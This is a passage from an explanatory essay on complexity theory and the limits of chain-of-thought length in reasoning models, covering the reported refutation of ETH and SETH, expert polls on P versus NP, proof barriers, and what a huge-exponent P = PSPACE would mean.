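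Yang, Srebro and colleagues' longest search for a quantified formula with 10 variables took 151,661 tokens. If each extra variable doubles that length, 11 variables would take about 303,000 tokens, which is too long for a context of 256,000. In the worst case, an ordinary chain of thought in this format can therefore handle only very small formulas. To handle larger ones, a model would have to write more compactly, skip branches or delete finished work.

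PSPACE-complete tasks are also harder to score than NP-complete ones. If a model claims that a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, the experimenter can ask for the assignment and check it. A true quantified formula has no known short certificate, so a test usually compares the model's yes-or-no answer with a solver's. A model that answers half the questions correctly may only be guessing. Pairs of nearly identical formulas with opposite answers, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, would make guessing less effective.

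### What a curve of token counts can show

Hazra and colleagues describe the growth of R1's output as polynomial. For formulas with at most 10 variables, no measurement could distinguish this from exponential growth. Take the two functions

1,000 × 1.05^n  and  1,000 × (1 + 0.0488n + 0.00119n^2).

Up to n = 10, the exponential function and the polynomial differ by less than 2%, far less than the variation between two runs of the same model. At n = 200, the exponential gives about 17 million tokens and the polynomial about 58,000. Testing larger inputs still cannot rule out polynomial growth, because some polynomial fits any finite set of measurements.

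Experiments on a few models and input lengths can't settle P ≠ NP or the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which concern all algorithms and all input lengths. If a model solved every test formula with up to 1,000 variables using n^2 tokens, that would be remarkable, but it wouldn't refute either conjecture. The test formulas might not include the hardest ones, and the model might fail at 2,000 variables. Even if every known model needed exponentially many tokens, a better method could still exist.

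The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis are slower than older ones at every size that anyone could test, so measuring their running time could not have revealed that the hypothesis was false. The refutation required a proof about what happens as n grows without limit.

### Do complexity limits matter in practice?

Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes nearly every step of some writers' argument that computational complexity will keep AI from having large effects. They reason that if most interesting problems are NP-hard or worse, even a vastly more capable system can solve only slightly larger problems than people can, and will gain little from doing so.

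The essay's central objection is that the hardness results apply to algorithms that must give an exact answer on every input, which real tasks rarely demand. Its example is the Travelling Salesman problem, which is NP-hard. Researchers have nevertheless found the optimal tour for an instance with 85,900 cities, and a tour within 0.0474% of the optimum for a map of 1,904,711 cities. People can also specialise an algorithm to the inputs that occur in practice, or change the task, for example by having a warehouse robot with poor vision follow lines on the floor.

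The essay adds that complexity classes ignore constant factors, so two systems in the same class can differ enormously in speed, and that a small advantage on one task can have large consequences. It quotes Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time to defeat humanity, only better heuristics than people have. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI.

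That goes too far. In *Complexity no bar to AI*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter replies that computational complexity is "a decent heuristic" for how hard a task is, especially if one looks at the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. Solvers' results support this, since they handle random formulas far from the boundary much more easily than those near it.

More computing power also helps less than the essay's thousandfold or millionfold increases suggest, at least where the search really is exponential. With a 3-SAT algorithm that takes 1.30703^n steps, a millionfold increase adds only about 52 variables to the largest instance that can be solved in the same time.

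Approximation doesn't always help either. If every clause has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction above 7/8, even for satisfiable formulas. For other tasks, an approximate answer is useless. To prove that a circuit never produces a certain error, an engineer needs to know that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

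Gwern's objections to the claim that complexity makes powerful AI impossible are convincing, but they don't weaken the bounds on chain length, which apply to a model that must be right on every input. How much being right on every input matters depends on who chooses the inputs. Gwern's essay mentions Quicksort, a sorting method that is usually fast but takes quadratic time on certain lists. An attacker who can supply those lists can overload a server that relies on Quicksort. A reasoning model with a fixed token budget has the same weakness if someone can find inputs on which it runs out of tokens or gives a wrong answer.

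## How far the remaining conjectures are trusted

A conditional bound on chain length is only as reliable as the conjecture it assumes. The five main conjectures used for such bounds form a sequence in which each implies the next:

SETH ⇒ ETH ⇒ SH ⇒ P ≠ NP ⇒ P ≠ PSPACE.

P ≠ PSPACE is the weakest claim and therefore the safest. The refutation of ETH also refuted SETH but left the three conjectures to the right of ETH open.

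| Conjecture | What would refute it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SETH | k-SAT in time 2^(cn) for every k, with a single c < 1 | false |
| ETH | 3-SAT in time 2^(cn) for every c > 0 | false |
| SH | 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for some c < 1 | open |
| P ≠ NP | 3-SAT in polynomial time | open |
| P ≠ PSPACE | TQBF in polynomial time | open |

Proving P = NP would require a much larger improvement in algorithms than refuting SH. For a million variables, exhaustive search takes 2^1,000,000 steps. The algorithms that refuted ETH take about 2^710,000 steps if the hidden constant is 1. An algorithm that runs in 2^(n^0.9) steps, which would refute SH, would take about 2^251,000. One that runs in n^10 steps, which would prove P = NP, would take about 2^199.

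Papers from November 2026, including those by Brunner and colleagues and by Molter, still treat P ≠ NP as an assumption. P versus PSPACE is also unresolved, because a proof of P = PSPACE would have settled P versus NP, and nobody has proved P ≠ PSPACE.

### Three polls on P versus NP

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled his field three times. He published the latest results in 2019 in a guest article for Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

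| Poll | Answers | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Undecided or other | P ≠ NP among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 30 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 14 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 0 | 88% |

Lipton (2024), in *Guess Which Way?*, reads the rise from 61% to 83% and then 88% as growing confidence. The last column doesn't support this, since the balance among people who took a side hardly moved. The main change was the disappearance of undecided answers, and in 2019 Gasarch switched from free-form answers to an online form that offered a choice of answers.

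In Gasarch's poll, 99% of the respondents known to have worked seriously on the problem said P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the others. Lance Fortnow compared people who think P = NP to people who think Elvis is alive.

One question tested how firmly respondents believed P ≠ NP. They had to imagine that three eminent theorists had announced that somebody had settled the problem, without saying which way, and guess the answer. Of the 89 people who answered, all of whom were supposed to believe P ≠ NP, 17 would guess P = NP. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a single clever algorithm could prove P = NP tomorrow, while a proof of P ≠ NP seems far away.

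The poll also covered some of the assumptions needed for larger models and sampled tokens. Ninety of 99 respondents thought that satisfiability has no polynomial-size circuits, though many added that they were much less sure of this than of P ≠ NP. Of the experts, 98% thought that P = BPP, but only 60% of the others did.

Gasarch didn't ask about ETH, SETH or P versus PSPACE in his poll, so there are no poll figures to compare with what happened in October 2026. One respondent, Paul Beame, said that a lot now depended on SETH, that it could plausibly be false even if P ≠ NP, and that the next poll should include it.

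### Williams's estimates

In *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, which circulated from 2018 and was published in 2019, Ryan Williams put the probability of P ≠ PSPACE at 90%, P ≠ NP at 80%, ETH at 70% and SETH at 25%. He warned that the figures were not rigorous and that their order mattered more than their values.

Williams was right to doubt SETH, but he gave ETH a 70% chance of being true, and it has since been refuted. In an interview with Peterman, *MIT Complexity Theorist*, recorded before the refutation, he said he first put the probability of P ≠ NP at about 75% and raised it to 80% after Scott Aaronson protested. He went no higher because surprising algorithms turn up often, whereas lower bounds, when someone manages to prove one, nearly always confirm what people expected. He had repeatedly had to correct his own intuition about what algorithms can do.

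On the blog Computational Complexity (2018), Fortnow called a 20% chance of P = NP "nearly 20% too high". He thought the big surprises had stopped in the early 1990s. Later results, such as a polynomial-time test for prime numbers, had surprising proofs, but the results themselves surprised nobody. He also noted that there was no non-trivial algorithm for general NP problems such as circuit satisfiability. This is still largely true, because translating a large circuit into 3-SAT, like translating Subset Sum, adds too many variables for the new algorithms to help.

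Taken literally, Williams's numbers imply that a refutation of ETH would lower the probability of P ≠ NP from 80% to one third. ETH implies P ≠ NP, so the 80% consists of 70% for the case where ETH is true and 10% for the case where ETH is false but P ≠ NP still holds. The case where ETH is false has a total probability of 30%, and P ≠ NP holds in 10 of those 30 points. P ≠ PSPACE holds in 20 of them, so its probability would be two thirds.

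This calculation treats all failures of ETH alike, which is a mistake. ETH could have failed because of a polynomial-time algorithm, but it failed by only a factor of about √(log n) in the exponent. If, purely for illustration, such a discovery was five times as likely if P ≠ NP as if P = NP, the odds change from 10 : 20 to 50 : 20, and P ≠ NP is back at about 71%. Somebody who started at 99% would end up much higher. But it seems hard to defend a calculation in which the refutation of ETH makes no difference to P ≠ NP.

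### Barriers to a proof

Three theorems explain why the usual methods can't settle P versus NP.

**Relativization.** An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question about one fixed problem in a single step. In 1975, Baker, Gill and Solovay showed that P = NP if all machines can use one particular oracle, and P ≠ NP if they can use a different one. An argument that works with every oracle therefore cannot settle whether P = NP. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem is an argument of this kind.

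Many proofs that a function has no small circuits are "natural proofs", which identify a property that is easy to test for, that most functions have, and that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich showed in the 1990s that such a test would break widely trusted cryptography by distinguishing pseudorandom functions from random ones. *A Panel on P vs NP* (Lipton, 2017) gives the example of the discrete logarithm problem, which is used in cryptography. A natural proof that this problem is hard for circuits would itself make it easier for circuits to solve.

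**Algebrization.** The proof that IP = PSPACE avoids the relativization barrier by turning formulas into polynomials. Aaronson and Wigderson showed in 2008 that this technique cannot settle P versus NP, even when combined with methods that work for every oracle.

The relativization and algebrization barriers apply to P versus PSPACE in the same way. For example, an oracle for TQBF makes P and PSPACE equal if queries are limited to polynomial length.

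The barriers concern methods of proof, so they are no reason to think the conjectures are false. But they make the track record of hardness conjectures misleading. Because a single algorithm can refute such a conjecture, while proving one takes a kind of mathematics that nobody has yet, we should expect to see some refuted and almost none proved, even if most are true.

Better algorithms sometimes lead to proofs that problems are hard. Williams used a slightly faster satisfiability algorithm for certain shallow circuits to prove that those circuits can't solve every problem in NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP. His square-root simulation is also an algorithm, and a much stronger version would prove P ≠ PSPACE. In notes on a talk from April 2025, Williams describes this as a very strange way to separate the two classes.

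### The evidence for each open conjecture

The traditional argument for **P ≠ NP** is that thousands of researchers have looked for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems and failed. The refutation of ETH weakens this argument, because researchers had also failed for 27 years to find a subexponential 3-SAT algorithm. Cook reported an elementary refutation a month after the first ones. A short proof is easier to find once the theorem is known to be true, but the episode still shows that a large community can overlook an 18-page argument for decades.

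A second argument for P ≠ NP is that, for many problems, the known algorithms stop improving exactly where NP-hardness begins, which would be odd if P = NP. For example, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses in a 3-SAT formula on average, and Håstad proved that doing better is NP-hard. A single overlap between an algorithm and a hardness proof would have established P = NP. Aaronson, in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, argues along these lines against people who regard the conjecture as dogma. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, agrees with Aaronson that other sciences would by now have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature.

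ETH also had coincidences in its favour. Many problems on planar networks have algorithms that take time 2^(O(√n)), and ETH ruled out 2^(o(√n)). ETH was false despite this impressive match, but SH still explains the √n up to an arbitrarily small change in the power 1/2. The coincidences were therefore evidence for something true but less precise than ETH.

A third argument for P ≠ NP, though not a proof, is that P = NP would have very strange consequences. Finding a solution would be about as easy as checking one, and most of the cryptography in use would be insecure in principle. Dmytro Taranovsky, who agrees with the majority that P ≠ NP, wrote in Gasarch's poll that we fundamentally don't understand computation. Aaronson names Richard Lipton as an accomplished theorist who publicly recommends agnosticism.

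All the evidence for P ≠ NP also supports **P ≠ PSPACE**. P = PSPACE would require two surprising equalities, P = NP and NP = PSPACE. The second would mean that every true quantified formula, and every winning position in a game like generalised Hex, has a short certificate.

The main reason to doubt the remaining conjectures is that intuitions about memory have been poor. Williams told Peterman that most people expected t/log t to be about the least memory needed to simulate t steps, a limit that stood for 50 years. A colleague he sent his improvement to refused to read past the abstract. But his result showed that memory is more powerful than people thought, which, if anything, makes P ≠ PSPACE more plausible.

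**SH** has the least evidence behind it. It dates from 1990, but from 1999 most researchers worked with ETH instead, so few tried to refute SH itself. Its failure would also have far smaller consequences than P = NP, because an algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps would break no cryptography and collapse no complexity classes. The best evidence for SH is that both new algorithms save only about √(log n) in the exponent, and there is no obvious way to increase this saving to a fixed power of n.

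Brunner and colleagues call SH plausible, and they devote a section of their paper to hypotheses that could replace it. They also mention a series of stronger conjectures by Li, one for each value of c, that satisfiability on formulas of length L has no randomised algorithm running in time 2^(L/(log L)^c). The new algorithms refute these for every c below 1/2, and the rest are open. SH could still be true even if every conjecture in the series were refuted, because for any c, L/(log L)^c is larger than L^(1−ε) when L is large enough.

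### The 3SUM and shortest-path hypotheses

Three weeks before the refutation of ETH, two other standard hypotheses were refuted, one about 3SUM and one about all-pairs shortest paths. In 3SUM, the task is to find three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number a, starts with the smallest and largest numbers. If their sum is more than −a, it replaces the larger with the next number down, and if the sum is less, it replaces the smaller with the next number up. This takes about n steps for each a, or n^2 in total. In his interview with Peterman, Williams could report only improvements by logarithmic factors. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network, and the standard method takes about n^3 steps.

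The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses stated that no algorithm can reduce the exponents 2 and 3, respectively, by a fixed amount. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, reduced them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. According to a note on the paper by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

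Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM exponent saves about 1.6% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers. To halve the number of steps, the input must have about 10^376 numbers for 3SUM and about 10^602 points for shortest paths.

The bounds on chain length are unaffected. The square-root rule gives no useful minimum for problems that take N^2 steps or fewer on an input of length N, so it never gave one for 3SUM. The same is true of shortest paths. A network of n points can have about n^2 connections, so the old running time of about n^3 is only about N^1.5 when measured by input length.

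### Reactions since October

Fortnow, who had already called ETH "toast", wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that a new book by his co-blogger Gasarch, with Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi, was "badly timed" because it covers the many results that assume ETH and SETH. Demaine also co-wrote *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The paper contrasts a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant" with its own finding that many of the old bounds survive with slightly smaller exponents. A group at the University of California San Diego, where Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed ETH, worked on the same repair and proved that the surviving hypothesis is equally strong for every fixed clause length of three or more.

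According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Impagliazzo found the first version OpenAI sent "completely unreadable", and the team prepared a clearer one before publication. Williams, who recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi for the review, said OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. An open letter, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, invited other theorists to take part. The plans include a fully human-readable proof, an online review meeting before the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027. Bart Jansen of Eindhoven University of Technology said the pace of such results made one think about the future of mathematics, algorithms and academia as a whole.

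许 also describes the refutation as an important step towards solving P versus NP. That is doubtful, because the new algorithms are far from running in polynomial time.

### Two readings of the failures

On one reading, only conjectures about exact exponents have failed. 3SUM, shortest paths, SETH and the k-Clique Hypothesis fit this description well. ETH doesn't quite fit, because it specified no constant, which is why many people considered it much safer than SETH.

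The failed conjectures were all refuted by very small improvements. Under each one, some known running time was optimal up to a certain kind of factor, and the new algorithms are only just fast enough to contradict this. P ≠ NP and P ≠ PSPACE can't fail in this way, and SH could fail only through a much larger saving than anyone has found. Some conjectures that a small improvement would refute have not been refuted, including the bound for orthogonal vectors and the hypothesis that satisfiability with clauses of any length takes about 2^n steps.

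The other reading, which has old precedents, is that experts were too confident about hardness in general. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* describes how Soviet researchers in the 1950s and 1960s studied whether exhaustive search can be avoided, and how one of them, Yablonski, published a mistaken proof that it can't. In the 1930s, Karl Menger asked whether the Travelling Salesman problem requires trying all n! tours, and in the 1960s a simple method reduced this to about 2^n steps. The same survey called SETH well accepted in January 2026, nine months before SETH was refuted.

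Still, people who accepted these hypotheses didn't always believe them. Williams told Peterman that he was on record as not believing SETH, and that his failed attempts to refute it had led him to other results. He also said Impagliazzo always stressed that he and Paturi had deliberately chosen the word "hypothesis" over "conjecture" because they wanted to put forward something controversial. An Institute for Advanced Study abstract for *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* says that ETH and SETH have many consequences whether they are true or false. This usefulness explains much of their popularity. SETH implied that a whole range of textbook algorithms were optimal, which Williams called a convenient worldview, but that convenience isn't evidence that SETH is true.

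The first reading, restated in terms of margins, explains the pattern better. But the second is right that decades of failed human attempts are weaker evidence for the remaining conjectures than most people assumed. This applies to P ≠ NP as much as it did to ETH, and 99% confidence is too high if it rests mainly on failed attempts. AI systems that can refute ETH within days provide a new test. So far they have found no polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, which is only weak evidence after a few months but will grow stronger with each year that they don't find one.

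Forecasts of when P versus NP will be settled deserve even less trust. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, recalls that *New Scientist* once put the chance of a resolution by 2024 at roughly 50%.

### If P equalled PSPACE with a huge exponent

If someone proved P = PSPACE with an algorithm that decides TQBF in n^1000 steps, the superpolynomial bound on chain length for TQBF would be false, as would the corresponding bounds for planning, Sokoban and 3-SAT. In Merrill and Sabharwal's model, some fixed transformer would decide TQBF using a chain of about n^1000 tokens.

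A satisfiability algorithm that takes n^1000 steps would have no practical use. For n = 100, the chain would have 10^2000 tokens, compared with about 10^30 for exhaustive search. If n is both the number of variables and the length of the formula, the algorithm's chain would be shorter only beyond about 13,750 variables, where both methods take more than 10^4,100 tokens. A model with a realistic token budget would fail on the same hard formulas as before. An algorithm that takes n^3 steps could be practical, because a chain for n = 100 would need only about a million tokens.

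The bounds that don't depend on a conjecture, such as those for generalised chess and for writing out the moves of the Tower of Hanoi, would still hold.

Donald Knuth, answering Gasarch's poll in Hemaspaandra's column, stressed that P = NP would only mean that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, not that anyone knows one. His example is a theorem about networks that guarantees fast tests for infinitely many properties, although researchers can carry out the test for only a few of them. CoT(t(n)) is defined by the existence of a suitable transformer, so an existence proof would refute the bound for TQBF even if nobody could write down the transformer's weights.
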